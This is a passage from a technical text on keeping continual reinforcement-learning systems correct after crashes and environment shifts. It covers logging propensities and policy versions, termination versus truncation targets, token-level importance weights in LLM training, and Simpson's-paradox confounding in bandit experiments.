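The error favors whatever the newer policy preferred. Version 43 showed B often, but the old propensities for B are low, so each of those displays gets a large weight. The learner therefore favors B, as version 43 did, although A is better.

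A click rate of 107% is obviously wrong, but the error is harder to see in a larger log. If 20 minutes of mismatched records enter a full day's data, B's estimate rises from 5% to 6.4%, which is plausible and puts it ahead of A. Engineers can catch this without click data: for each article, they add up 1/p over the records in which it appeared and divide by the total number of records. The result should be close to 1. For B it would be about 1.28 over the whole day, too far from 1 to be due to chance with 1.44 million page views.

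### What to record

A log with the following fields would prevent these errors and those of the previous section.

| Field | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Event key | Counting a replayed event twice, or joining a click to the wrong decision |
| Context as seen at decision time | Training on information that changed or arrived after the decision |
| Action chosen and action executed | Crediting the policy with somebody else's override |
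| Propensity | Weighting a decision by another policy's probabilities |
| Policy version | Crediting one model with another's results, or training on decisions that are too old |
| Event time | Crediting late clicks to whatever was on the page when they arrived |
| Processing time | Replaying events in a different order from the live run |
| Outcome status (observed, absent or unknown) | Recording a lost click as a failure |
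| Incident identifier | Losing track of which records a fault affected |

An outcome is absent if the join window closed without a click while the feed was working, and unknown if the feed was down. The incident identifier links a record to a known fault. Engineers often discover a fault hours later, so they need to be able to add the identifier to existing records.

Each policy version needs a unique label, because step numbers repeat after a rollback. If a run reaches step 1,000, returns to step 800 and then reaches step 1,000 again, it produces two different models with the same step number. *AutoRL* deals with this by recording the parent run and starting checkpoint of every resumed run.

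The Decision Service records each decision with the identifier of the policy that made it, and stores every policy under its identifier. The learner may receive events out of order, so it saves the order in which it processed them, along with any resets of its learning rate. The software seeds its random-number generator with the event key and an application identifier, so the random draws are repeatable too.

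Agarwal and colleagues used the MSN simulation from their test of uneven delays to study four other errors in the record, all of which they had encountered in practice. Overriding the action in 10% of the training records, without changing the recorded probability, made the policy's estimated performance on the training and test data differ by a factor of 3.0. Replacing the reader's browsing history with default values in 20% of records gave a factor of 1.2, and deleting demographic information gave 2.4. Accidentally including the chosen action among the inputs had the largest effect, a factor of 8.7.

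Replaying data makes errors in the context more likely. If the log contains only a pointer to the reader's profile, a learner that replays the morning's events in the afternoon looks up the afternoon's profile. By then the browsing history may include the click the model is supposed to predict, a situation close to the 8.7-times case.

Overrides also cause problems during normal service. MSN's editors sometimes lock a breaking story in place, so readers see it whatever the policy chose. In *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot*, Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues (2019) call overriding perhaps the worst way for hand-written rules to interfere with a learner, because the correct probability of the final action is hard to recover even when that action is logged. They rebuilt Microsoft's support bot so that essential rules remove forbidden actions before the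 random draw. The recorded propensity is then the probability of the action the user saw. They also give the rules version numbers. Changing a rule can alter the probabilities even if the model stays the same, so a policy version should cover the rules and settings as well as the weights.

A recorded propensity can also look correct and be wrong, as happened with the bot. An earlier version seeded its random draws with a supposedly unique identifier from another system. When that identifier started arriving empty for a large fraction of the data, offline estimates stopped matching live results, probably because identical seeds produce identical draws. An action with a recorded probability of 10% might then appear every time or never. Karampatziakis and colleagues now run statistical tests for this. They also keep the learner's log separate from ordinary diagnostic logs, since a developer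 who changes a field in a diagnostic log may not know that a model trains on it.

### The cost of waiting

While engineers check the records, the site keeps using a policy that is going out of date. Agarwal and colleagues measured how much this lowers the click rate by training a policy on one day of MSN data and testing it on the next two days without updates. Compared with policies trained on each day's own data, it achieved 73% of the click rate on the second day and 46% on the third.

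These figures probably overstate the loss from a stopped learner, because a live learner doesn't have a full day's data until the day is over. They also come from a single three-day period on a news site, where most of the articles change. Still, they suggest that a stop of a day or more causes a large loss. They don't show the loss from a one-hour stop, which depends on whether important news breaks during that hour.

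A system with enough traffic can discard a learner whose history is in doubt and start again from nothing. In a replay of a day of MSN data, a new policy overtook the editors' own ranking after 65,000 decisions. At 1,000 requests a second, MSN collects that many in about a minute. The example site, with 1,000 page views a minute, would need over an hour.

### A loss that nobody could assign

In *OOM-RL II*, Liu and Chen (2026) document what happens when version records are missing. They studied their own live system for trading Chinese shares, which people and AI coding agents kept modifying while it ran. Between March and June 2026, the account lost 14.8% while an index of large Chinese companies rose 5.7%. It then gained 15.2% from July to September while the index fell 12.5%.

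The records show seven changes to code and configuration between March 10 and June 28, including two to the way the system loaded its predictions. Each date is when somebody recorded a change, not when the live system started using it, and no complete record linked each recommendation to the software that produced it. Liu and Chen therefore could not establish that a single model was in use throughout the loss or that the same model made the later gains, so they could not conclude that a model failed when the market changed and later recovered.

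The executed trades also differed from the recommended ones, because a human operator replaced shares that were impossible to buy at the opening. The market may explain part of the loss. Adjusting for three measures of investment style reduced the estimated underperformance from 58% to 25% a year, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

One proposal is to give each recommendation an identifier that links to permanent copies of the code, configuration, model and inputs behind it, with a separate link to the resulting trade. A missing link should be marked as missing, and not filled in later with the latest version. Its proposers have not yet tested this scheme.

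Even complete records would show only which version acted, not whether another version would have lost less. A site can estimate that too if it randomizes its choices and logs the probability of each one.

### When the policy changes mid-response

In language-model training, a single response can come from several policy versions even without a crash. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token counts as an action. Long responses take minutes, and the trainer may finish several updates before the model finishes one.

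In *PipelineRL*, Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) briefly pause generation after each update, load the new weights and continue the unfinished responses. The early tokens of a long response therefore come from older versions of the model than the later ones. In an experiment on mathematics problems, a model with 7 billion parameters learned about twice as fast as with conventional training, although they partly estimated the conventional method's speed from runs on fewer machines.

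The log therefore needs a version and a probability for every token. *Li²SAO* (2026) gives the usual correction, which multiplies the update for each token by

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{v_t}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where π_θ is the current policy and v_t is the version that produced token t. If version 7 chose a token with probability 0.2 and the current policy would choose it with probability 0.3, the weight is 1.5. A system that attributed the token to the current version would give it a weight of 1 and make no correction.

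These weights only approximate the exact correction, which for a whole response is the product of all its token ratios, as *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) explains. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more likely under the new policy, the product is about 21,000, and that one response would outweigh the rest of the batch. Weighting each token separately avoids this but does not correct for the preceding text, which also came from an older policy. The learner may therefore settle on a somewhat different policy from the one that exact correction would produce.

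Systems differ in how much mixing of policies they allow. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLAX*, describe an Apple system that prevents mixing within a response by discarding unfinished responses whenever it loads new model weights. In most experiments, it accepts finished responses up to 32 updates old. Piché and colleagues keep everything but cap the importance weights at 5. *Motif 3* (2026) describes an age limit of one update, with importance weights between 0.2 and 5. In the system behind *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the learner ignores tokens that are too old or whose probability has changed too much, and drops the whole response if too few fresh tokens remain.

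Discarding unfinished work introduces a bias of its own. Suppose interruptions come at random, once every 20 minutes on average. A response that takes one minute then has a 95% chance of finishing, and one that takes ten minutes has a 61% chance. The learner sees too few long responses and may misjudge whether long reasoning pays off. Restarting an interrupted response from the prompt would keep the task in the data, but the new attempt is more likely to survive if it is short. (An interrupted agent also needs its files and running programs back, a problem that *Belayer* (2026) addresses.)

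A similar bias appears at startup, when short responses finish first and fill the early batches. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describes generating several batches in advance and then drawing each training batch from the full range of lengths. A restart that empties the store of finished responses would need the same precaution.

### Store the probability or recalculate it?

*FlashREINFORCE* (2026) recommends storing the probability that the text-generation software gave each token when sampling it, because the training software can calculate a slightly different value from the same weights. Zhou and colleagues instead keep a copy of the old policy and recalculate its probabilities, after adjusting the trainer's calculations to match the generator's. In a controlled comparison, this reduced the 95th percentile of the differences between the two policies' log-probabilities from 0.044 to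 0.020 and made training steadier.

Both approaches can work while everything is running, but the stored number is safer for recovery after a crash. Recalculation requires the right old weights, exactly matched software and the right cache, where a language model keeps intermediate results for the text so far to save time. If new weights continue from a cache that old weights produced, the next token's probability differs from what either set of weights would produce alone.

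In a test with responses of up to 2,048 tokens, Piché and colleagues found that keeping the old cache moved the model only slightly further from its current policy. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied coding tasks of up to 100 turns, using a model that combines a cache with recurrent memory. They found that leaving either outdated changed the model's token probabilities, so they rebuild both after every update. The two findings are compatible because longer tasks span more updates and the models differ. Rebuilding, together with other repairs to the training system, helped raise the success rate on 160 practice tasks from around 80% to 93%, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rebuilding.

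Poor scheduling can also make data too old. Liu and colleagues found one generation server handling 186 requests while others had 8, which left many responses too old to use. Spreading the work evenly cut the number of responses discarded per update from 27 to 0.8.

### Rerunning the live system offline

Most current training software can resume after a crash. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists some way of recovering the training state in 13 of 14 frameworks. The resumed run may still be incorrect, and the strictest check is to repeat the live run offline.

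Engineers rerun the learner from a stored checkpoint, feeding in the logged events in their recorded order, applying the same learning-rate resets and comparing each policy version with the one the live system saved. They can also repeat every decision from its context, policy version and random seed. The first mismatch narrows the search to the records processed between two saves, which is about 5,000 records if the learner saves a version every five minutes and processes 1,000 records a minute. In the 9:38 crash, if the restarted learner had counted some records twice, the rerun would match version 42 but not the next saved version.

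Exact comparison requires reproducible arithmetic, which is hard to guarantee for large models. Computers round sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and graphics processors don't always keep the order fixed. Zhou and colleagues use Google's TPU chips, which keep it fixed. Their system saves the model's step number, its progress through the prompts and its random-number state, so that a restarted run selects the same prompts. When other jobs took over the machines during their experiments, training resumed with no visible change in the reward curve. This evidence from real interruptions is encouraging, but a reward curve is a much coarser check than comparing the models themselves. Agarwal and colleagues had not tested exact reruns with several learners working in parallel.

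A rerun also reproduces any wrong labels in the log. If the live learner trained on 20 minutes of false zeros, the rerun will train on them too and match the live learner perfectly, so engineers have to check the outcome status separately.

At MSN, Agarwal and colleagues traced several failures by finding where the rerun departed from the live run. In some cases, the pipeline had dropped data. Reproducing runs also let them rule out their own components when the fault lay in the learning software. One model performed poorly because engineers had initialized it from another model whose training data covered too narrow a range. This triggered a bug that reset the limits on the model's predictions to values incompatible with the actual rewards, which were −1 and 0.

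## What a stop does to estimates of future reward

Even with a complete log, somebody has to decide how the learner should value the last decision before a stop. Bootstrapping needs the next state, which may be missing from the log or come hours later.

### Three targets for the same step

Suppose a controller earns a reward of 1 every minute and γ is 0.99. A steady reward of 1 is worth 1/(1 − 0.99), so the state's value is 100. The controller then goes down for two hours. The learner could use any of three targets for the last step before the stop:

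$$y_{\text{termination}} = r_{t+1}$$

$$y_{\text{truncation}} = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

$$y_{\text{gap}} = r_{t+1} + \gamma^{k} V(s_{t+k})$$

No reward is possible after termination, so the second term disappears. Truncation cuts off a process that could have continued, so the learner bootstraps as usual. The third target applies when the next decision comes k steps later, with no reward in between. Researchers call this form semi-Markov because the time between decisions can vary.

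| Treatment of the stop | Target | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Termination | 1 | Reward collected before the stop |
| Truncation, ignoring the gap | 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 | Future reward if the stop had not happened |
| Gap of 120 steps | 1 + 0.99¹²⁰ × 100 ≈ 30.9 | Future reward including the two lost hours |

Treating a stop as termination distorts the estimate most when the stop is short. After a two-minute restart, the gap target is 99, but the termination target is still 1.

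The error also fades slowly. If the learner moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward each target, one false termination lowers the value from 100 to 90.1. The next ordinary minute gives a target of 1 + 0.99 × 90.1, or about 90.2, which is barely higher because it is based on the same wrong estimate. Correcting half the error takes about 690 updates, or eleven and a half hours of normal running.

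### Does the stop belong to the task?

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the choice with a car race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, nothing after the line counts, so the car can cross it at a speed that would make it crash a moment later. If it is a truncation, the learner values the last lap as though the race continued, so the car drives more cautiously and finishes a little later.

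The same reasoning applies to deployed systems. When a customer closes an account, the closure is a termination because the service can earn nothing more from that customer. When a data center loses power, truncation gives a fair comparison between the recommender's decisions because none of them could have prevented the outage. When a warehouse robot jams itself and waits two hours for a technician, the learner should count the lost time because another action would have avoided the wait.

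Counting the time lost to a power failure would do less harm than one might expect, because a loss that is the same on average for every action doesn't favor any of them. But a single long outage lowers the estimate for whichever action came last, and if that action is rarely used, its estimate may take a long time to recover.

Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, show how much the choice can change behavior. Continuing tasks, such as content recommendation, have no natural end. In their simulations, a walking robot that fell lost 10 points and returned to its starting position. One learner counted rewards only up to the fall, and another also counted the rewards after it. With one common algorithm, a humanoid robot trained the first way earned 6.2 points per step and fell 1.4 times in 10,000 steps, while one trained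 the second way earned 8.0 points per step and fell 164 times. The second policy is better if the 10-point penalty reflects how bad a fall is, but someone who has to repair the robot would probably prefer the first.

Engineers can also make the opposite mistake and bootstrap past a real end. If a recommender did this when subscribers closed their accounts, it would value an article that drove them away as if they had stayed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simple check that the target equals the immediate reward at every terminal step.

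### Evidence from time limits

Most experiments on this question use time limits in simulation. Researchers often cut training episodes short and start again elsewhere so that the learner sees more varied situations. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) call bootstrapping at such cuts "partial-episode bootstrapping". They argue that it is valid for any early end that the environment did not cause, which would include a server crash.

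Their Two-Goal Gridworld is a board with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite corner. Each move costs 1, staying put costs nothing, and every episode ends after three steps or at a goal. They trained three learners, which settled on different policies:

- A learner that treated the time limit as termination, without knowing how much time remained, always headed for the nearest goal, even when it could not get there in time.
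- A learner that also treated the limit as termination but knew the remaining time went to the nearest goal if it could reach it and otherwise stayed put.
- A learner that bootstrapped at the time limit always headed for the goal worth 50, which is the best policy when time is unlimited.

The first learner's mistake comes from averaging two kinds of target. Consider a square two moves from the larger goal. With two or three steps left it is worth 47.5, and with one step left it is worth 0. The first learner can't tell these cases apart. In a third of cases the episode ends after the move and the target is −1, and in the rest the learner bootstraps from the next square, which is worth 49. The estimate settles at

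$$\tfrac{2}{3}\,(-1 + 0.99 \times 49) + \tfrac{1}{3}\,(-1) \approx 31.3$$

which is wrong in both cases. Value also leaks to squares that are too far from a goal. By the same formula, a square four moves away would be worth about 12, although no episode is long enough to reach the goal from there. A service with unexplained stops mixes its targets in the same way if the software codes some of them as terminations and bootstraps through others.

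Pardo and colleagues also trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to move forward for as long as possible. With bootstrapping at the cuts, it trained on episodes of only 200 steps (300 in their detailed description) and learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours. The standard version did much worse, even with episodes of 1,000 steps. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, repeated the comparison with a different algorithm and also found large gains, especially for robots that rarely fall and so usually reach the time limit.

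Another of the 2018 experiments matters for systems that replay stored data after a restart. Earlier researchers had found that a large store of past experience could badly slow learning. Pardo and colleagues reproduced the effect on a grid with a 200-step limit, then removed most of it by bootstrapping at the limit. They attribute the slowdown to old records of where episodes ended, which become misleading because the learner reaches the limit in different places as its behavior improves. Labeling these time-limit endings as truncations keeps the old records usable.

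The same error distorts robot evaluation. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) describes how scoring every timed-out attempt as a failure makes a policy look worse than it is, and uses bootstrapping to reduce the bias.

*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) offers an alternative that needs no value estimate, which is to keep the simulation running past the limit until the remaining rewards hardly matter. If no reward exceeds r_max, running for n extra steps leaves out at most

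$$\frac{r_{\max}\,\gamma^{n}}{1-\gamma}$$

In the controller example, getting this below 1 takes 459 extra minutes. A crashed system can't run for those extra minutes, but the formula also indicates how many decisions a stop affects. A learner that uses complete returns could leave out the decisions made in the last 459 minutes before the outage.

### How Gymnasium came to separate the two signals

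Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI's Gym, is a widely used library of simulated environments. For years, each step in Gym returned a flag called "done", which meant only that the environment needed a reset. A separate field recorded whether a time limit was the reason, but many programmers didn't know about it. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that in July 2022, only one of the top four Google results for a tutorial on DQN, a popular value-learning algorithm, handled time limits correctly. The foundation's *v0.25.0 Release notes* call a majority of deep reinforcement learning implementations incorrect for this reason.

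They solved this by replacing "done" with two flags, "terminated" and "truncated". They had considered a new flag that would behave like the old one but carry extra information, and rejected it because old programs would have kept running and silently ignored the addition. With two flags, each step returns five values instead of four, so old programs fail and their owners have to look at the problem.

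They also rejected a design from Google's TensorFlow Agents library, in which each step returns a discount factor. That design would have suited systems in service, because one number can express all three treatments: 0 for termination, 0.99 for truncation and 0.30 for a gap of 120 steps. They objected that old code would again keep running, and that Gym was supposed to describe environments without assuming anything about the learning method. Some newer software still doesn't distinguish termination from truncation. According to *The Sharp Bits*, the documentation of the environment library gxm, this includes most such libraries built on JAX, a framework for fast numerical computing.

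Two flags are enough in a simulation, where no time passes between episodes. In a deployed system, the environment keeps changing during the stop, so the learner also needs the event times and incident identifiers from the log.

### Charging for lost time

*ReBound* (Honda, Kada and Hosogaya, 2026) compared the three treatments in one-tenth-scale car racing, a task with frequent interruptions. When the car hits a wall, a separate controller backs it away within a few seconds and the race continues. The learner loses points for the collision. If the software also codes the collision as a termination, the learner loses all the reward that would have followed, which Honda and colleagues call a hidden collision penalty.

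They tested several versions on three simulated courses, with five training runs each. These are the results on the smallest course, where each test ended at the first collision or after 500 steps:

| Treatment of a collision | Average return | Tests ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Termination | 52.9 | 70% |
| Gap ignored | 11.1 | 100% |
| Gap discounted by elapsed time | 47.4 | 50% |
| Termination, with reward centering | 18.2 | 23% |
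| Gap discounted by elapsed time, with reward centering | 139.7 | 3% |

Discounting by elapsed time helped only when combined with reward centering, which subtracts an estimate of the average reward from every reward. Without centering, a learner that bootstraps through every interruption has to estimate large, nearly equal values, and small errors can hide the differences between them. Wan and colleagues found that centering improved or maintained performance in all their tests. Honda and colleagues list no version that ignored the gap but used centering, so some of the poor result from ignoring the gap may come from unstable learning.

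Centering also changes what a false termination does. In the controller example, the average reward is 1, so after centering an ordinary minute is worth 0 and so is the state. The termination target is then 0 as well, which happens to be correct. In effect, zero now stands for an average future where it used to stand for no future at all. This protects a learner from miscoded outages, but it also hides the cost of a real ending. A gap that belongs to the task still has its full cost, because the learner subtracts the average reward for every lost minute:

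$$y = r_{t+1} - \bar r\,\frac{1-\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^{k}V(s_{t+k})$$

With k = 120 the target is −69.1, exactly as far below 0 as 30.9 is below 100.

The method also worked on a real car, which averaged 2.0 meters per second, compared with 1.4 with termination, but each version was trained only once. With a different learning algorithm in simulation, the method improved results on two courses and worsened them on the third. The evidence for elapsed-time discounting is therefore promising but limited, and it comes from interruptions that the policy caused.

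Discounting also limits how much a gap can cost. In the controller example, a two-hour stop costs 69 and a ten-hour stop costs 99, which is nearly the maximum. An operator who cares equally about every hour of service may prefer to maximize the average reward per unit of time. Yu, Wan and Sutton (2025), in *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration*, work with this equation:

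$$q(s,a) = r(s,a) - \bar r\,t(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} q(s',a')$$

Here q is the relative value of taking action a in state s, r is the expected reward, t is the expected time until the next decision, p is the probability of each next state, and r̄ is the best achievable reward rate. A two-hour stop now loses 119 minutes' worth of extra reward, and a ten-hour stop loses 599. Yu and colleagues prove that a learner can solve the equation from experience with finitely many states and actions, under certain technical conditions.

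But the learner has to estimate t from experience, and an outage can distort that estimate. Suppose it has tried an action ten times, and one try ran into a two-hour outage. The action then seems to take 12.9 minutes on average when it actually takes one minute. Unless engineers remove the outage from the recorded duration, the learner will avoid the action for being slow.

An outage can also distort the estimated reward rate r̄. In *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs*, Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues (2026) point out that the common method of dividing total reward by total time responds badly to rare extremes and lasting shifts. They propose a modified harmonic mean of the rates in individual steps, and test it on a two-state problem and on Bitcoin prices. This method counts a step with no reward as zero however long it lasts, so the estimate depends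 on how the software logs an outage. For example, suppose 999 of 1,000 steps each last a minute and earn 1. If the remaining step is a two-hour outage with no reward, the estimated rate is 0.999. If that step instead earns 1 and the log adds the outage to its duration, the estimate is 0.89. Dividing total reward by total time gives 0.89 in both cases.

### Other ways credit crosses a gap

Many learners look further ahead than one step, so correcting the one-step target is not enough. A common method, generalized advantage estimation, measures how much better a decision turned out than expected:

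$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,(1-d_t)\,A_{t+1}$$

The surprise δ is the one-step target minus V(s_t), and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far back in time later surprises have an effect. The flag d is 1 at a stop and 0 otherwise. *rl-triton* (Zehnder, 2026), a library for these calculations, sets d to 1 for both terminations and truncations. The two differ only in δ, which uses a next value of zero for a termination and the value of the state in which the process stopped for a truncation.

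Suppose λ is 0.95 and someone forgets the flag. The news site restarts just as a big story breaks, and the first decision after the restart has a surprise of +10. The last decision before the outage then gets 9.4 of undeserved credit, and the tenth-to-last gets 5.4.

Eligibility traces move credit in the same direction but work forwards through the log. The learner keeps a fading record of the states it has visited, and each new surprise updates all of them:

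$$z_t = \gamma\lambda\,(1-d_{t-1})\,z_{t-1} + \nabla V(s_t)$$

The reset uses the previous step's flag. Using the current step's flag would clear the trace one step too early, before the last reward can update the estimates for earlier states.

When training traces errors back through recurrent memory to earlier inputs, it should stop at an unrelated outage. Whether to blank the memory is a separate decision. The memory's contents still have to match the web server's, so the learner should blank them only where the server lost its own.

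| What carries credit | Stop outside the task | Lost time that belongs to the task |
|---|---|---|
| One-step target | Bootstrap from the state at the stop | Multiply the next state's value by γᵏ |
| Multi-step return | End the sum at the stop and add that state's value | Continue the sum, with γᵏ across the gap |
| Eligibility trace | Set to zero after the last update before the stop | Multiply by γᵏλ where γλ would normally apply |
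| Recurrent memory | Match the server's memory, but block training errors from crossing | Match the server's memory and add the elapsed time as an input |

The right-hand column follows from the gap target, and Honda and colleagues tested only its first row. Zehnder adds that when software trains on fixed-length stretches of the log, the learner should also bootstrap at the end of each stretch, because that end is not a stop. If a real truncation falls on the same step, the learner should count the future value only once.

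### When the next state is missing or out of date

Bootstrapping at a stop requires the state that followed the last action, and software can easily use the wrong one. When Gymnasium runs many simulations in parallel, one of its modes resets a finished simulation within the same step. Towers (2025) explains in *Deep Dive* that the observation it returns then belongs to the new episode, while the true final observation is in a separate field. The same mistake is easy to make with production logs, because the first record after a restart directly follows the last record before the crash. A ride-hailing system that made this mistake after going down at rush hour and coming back at 3 a.m. would estimate the value of its last rush-hour decision from empty streets.

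A crash may also destroy the final state before anything records it. The log should still hold the state in which the policy made its last decision, since the policy took that state as input. The learner can bootstrap from that state to estimate the return of the previous decision, and discard only the last decision. Discarding it loses little unless the last action caused the crash.

Even a correctly recorded state is of little use if its estimated value is wrong. Pardo and colleagues caution that bootstrapping needs reliable predictions, and a long outage can make them unreliable. Suppose demand halves during the two hours, so that the controller now earns 0.5 a minute and the state's true value is 50. Truncation still evaluates the last decision fairly, because the old value reflects the conditions under which the policy made that decision. With the gap target, a learner that already used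 the new value would get 1 + 0.30 × 50, or 16. This would penalize the last decision by about 69 for the outage and another 15 for the fall in demand.

In practice, the learner doesn't know the new value when it restarts. Its estimate is still 100, and if each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way to that update's target, it takes about eleven and a half hours to fall to 75. During that time, every decision looks worse than expected, however good it is.

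## Sudden changes in the environment that are credited to the policy

A fall in demand makes every decision look worse than expected until the learner's estimates adjust. It does more damage when it affects some options' records more than others. Continual learners tend to cause this unevenness because they keep moving traffic toward whatever looks best, so they serve a different mix of options before the change than after it.

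### How a better policy can look worse

Suppose the news site tests a new policy against its old one and gradually moves readers across. The old policy earns a click rate of 10% and the new one 11%. Then a major tournament ends, readers lose interest, and the rates fall by half, to 5% and 5.5%. The old policy has 90% of the traffic before the jump and 10% after it. With 10,000 page views in each period, the log shows:

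| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | 900 clicks from 9,000 views (10%) | 110 clicks from 1,000 views (11%) |
| After the jump | 50 clicks from 1,000 views (5%) | 495 clicks from 9,000 views (5.5%) |
| Both periods pooled | 950 clicks from 10,000 views (9.5%) | 605 clicks from 10,000 views (6.05%) |

The new policy is better in both periods, but its pooled average is much lower because most of its views came after the jump. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. If click rates had doubled instead, the new policy would have had the higher pooled average even if it had been slightly worse than the old one.

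Inverse-propensity weighting removes the error. It divides the clicks in each period by the share of traffic the policy had at the time:

$$\hat V_{\text{old}} = \frac{900/0.9 + 50/0.1}{20{,}000} = 7.5\%, \qquad \hat V_{\text{new}} = \frac{110/0.1 + 495/0.9}{20{,}000} = 8.25\%$$

These are estimates of what each policy would have achieved if it had received all the traffic in both periods. They are noisy because each of the new policy's 110 early clicks counts as ten. The standard error of the difference is about 0.67 percentage points, nearly as large as the difference itself. At 1,000 page views a minute, the site's operators would need about 100 minutes of data from each period to be confident that the new policy is better.

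*Best of Three Worlds* (Fiez, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of confounding in live marketing experiments at Amazon. Half the traffic went to Thompson sampling, a common algorithm that shows each message with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. The other half went to an algorithm that split its traffic evenly and dropped a message only when the evidence against it was strong. In one experiment, the second algorithm dropped message 1 after two weeks, while Thompson sampling eventually gave that message nearly all its traffic. The other messages had improved from about day 30, but Thompson sampling was showing them too rarely to measure the improvement.

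They explain the failure with a formula for the pooled average. If message i gets n_{i,t} views on day t and its true rate that day is μ_{i,t}, then for a fixed schedule of views the expected average is

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar\mu_i] = \sum_t \frac{n_{i,t}}{\sum_s n_{i,s}}\;\mu_{i,t}$$

Each message's average weights days by how much traffic the algorithm sent to that message, so two messages' averages can reflect different days. Fiez and colleagues ran dozens of these experiments and described only the most interesting. They report that such failures happen regularly and often go unnoticed, but they don't give a rate. The changes they describe also took days or weeks, so they are less direct evidence for sudden jumps.

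### A complete switch

Now suppose the site replaces the old policy entirely at the moment of the jump. The log shows a click rate of 10% before and 5.5% after, which has at least two explanations:

- Readers lost interest. The old policy would have fallen to 5%, so the new one is better.
- Nothing changed outside the site. The old policy would have stayed at 10%, so the new one is much worse.

Both cases produce the same log, so any estimator that uses only the log must give the same answer in both and be wrong in one. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. Inverse-propensity weighting fails too, because the old policy has no records after the jump. The formula counts that period as zero clicks and returns 5% for the old policy and 2.75% for the new one.

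Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, state the condition that a complete switch violates. Write π for the policy under evaluation and β_i for the one that made the decisions in period i. For every situation x, action a and period i, there must be some constant c such that

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\beta_i(a \mid x)} \le c$$

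In other words, any action that π might take must also have had a reasonable chance in every period.

The news site replaces its policy version every five minutes, so click rates alone don't give a fair comparison between versions. But the site chooses articles randomly, and each one still has at least a 3.3% chance of appearing after a switch, so the new version sometimes shows what the old version would have chosen. By weighting those views, the site can estimate how the old version would have done after the jump. If it always showed the article its current version ranked highest, it would have such views only where the two versions agreed.

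### Adding outside factors to the model

Qin and Russo (2023), in *Adaptive Experimentation in the Presence of Exogenous Nonstationary Variation*, propose a version of Thompson sampling that accounts for outside conditions. They call it deconfounded Thompson sampling. It models the reward of option i at time t as

$$R_t = \langle \theta^{(i)}, X_t \rangle + W_t$$

where X_t is a list of numbers describing the conditions, θ^(i) lists how well option i does under each condition, and W_t is random noise. The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The algorithm then judges each option by its average over a reference mix of conditions, x_pop:

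$$r(i) = \langle \theta^{(i)}, x_{\text{pop}} \rangle$$

In the example, X is (1, 0) before the jump and (0, 1) after it. The new policy's θ is (11%, 5.5%), and a reference mix of (½, ½) gives the same 8.25% as before. If the site expects readers' interest to stay low, it should use (0, 1) instead, which compares 5.5% with 5%.

The algorithm starts with a prior belief about all the θ values, a normal distribution with mean μ₁ and covariance Σ₁. After rewards R_1 to R_n, the belief has

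$$\Sigma = \Big(\Sigma_1^{-1} + \sigma^{-2}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} \phi_\ell\phi_\ell^{\top}\Big)^{-1}, \qquad \mu = \Sigma\Big(\Sigma_1^{-1}\mu_1 + \sigma^{-2}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} \phi_\ell R_\ell\Big)$$

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, and φ_ℓ contains the conditions X_ℓ in the positions belonging to the chosen option and zeros elsewhere. For each decision, the algorithm draws one set of θ values from this distribution and picks the option with the highest r(i). It therefore treats a low reward after the jump mainly as evidence about conditions after the jump.

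How much the learner can carry over between conditions depends on the prior. Qin and Russo's main example splits each θ value into an effect of the option, an effect of the day that all options share, and a remainder specific to that option and day. If the remainders are small, a gap between two options on Monday predicts the gap on Friday, and the learner can rule out poor options early. Fiez and colleagues' data from Amazon partly support the assumption of small remainders, because click rates moved a great deal from day to day but the gaps between messages were steadier.

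Qin and Russo prove that with k options the expected regret of a decision is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,\iota\,k\log k}{\text{Precision}}}$$

where ι is roughly constant if a single reward reveals little. Precision measures how accurately the learner could have known an option's average value by now if it had tested only that option from the start. It stays low until the important conditions have occurred, because no amount of testing on Monday shows how an option will do on Sunday.

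The simulated experiment ran for seven days with 100 decisions a day. By the end, deconfounded Thompson sampling had found a nearly optimal option and lost less reward than testing all options equally. Ordinary Thompson sampling failed, as did a variant of another popular method. This variant modeled the conditions correctly but always picked the option with the highest optimistic estimate, so on some days it tried only one option, which left the same gap in the data as a complete switch.

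The method works only if the recorded conditions explain all the outside change and the learner's choices don't affect later conditions. If the cause is unknown, the time period can serve as the condition. Fiez and colleagues doubt that engineers can specify such models in advance, because the trends and cycles in their data differed from one experiment to the next. A sudden jump is probably easier to model if engineers know when it happened, since a single before-and-after indicator may be enough. The method is designed to find one option that does well on average, so it is better suited to choosing between policy versions than between news stories that soon become outdated.

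### Baselines that use what happened later

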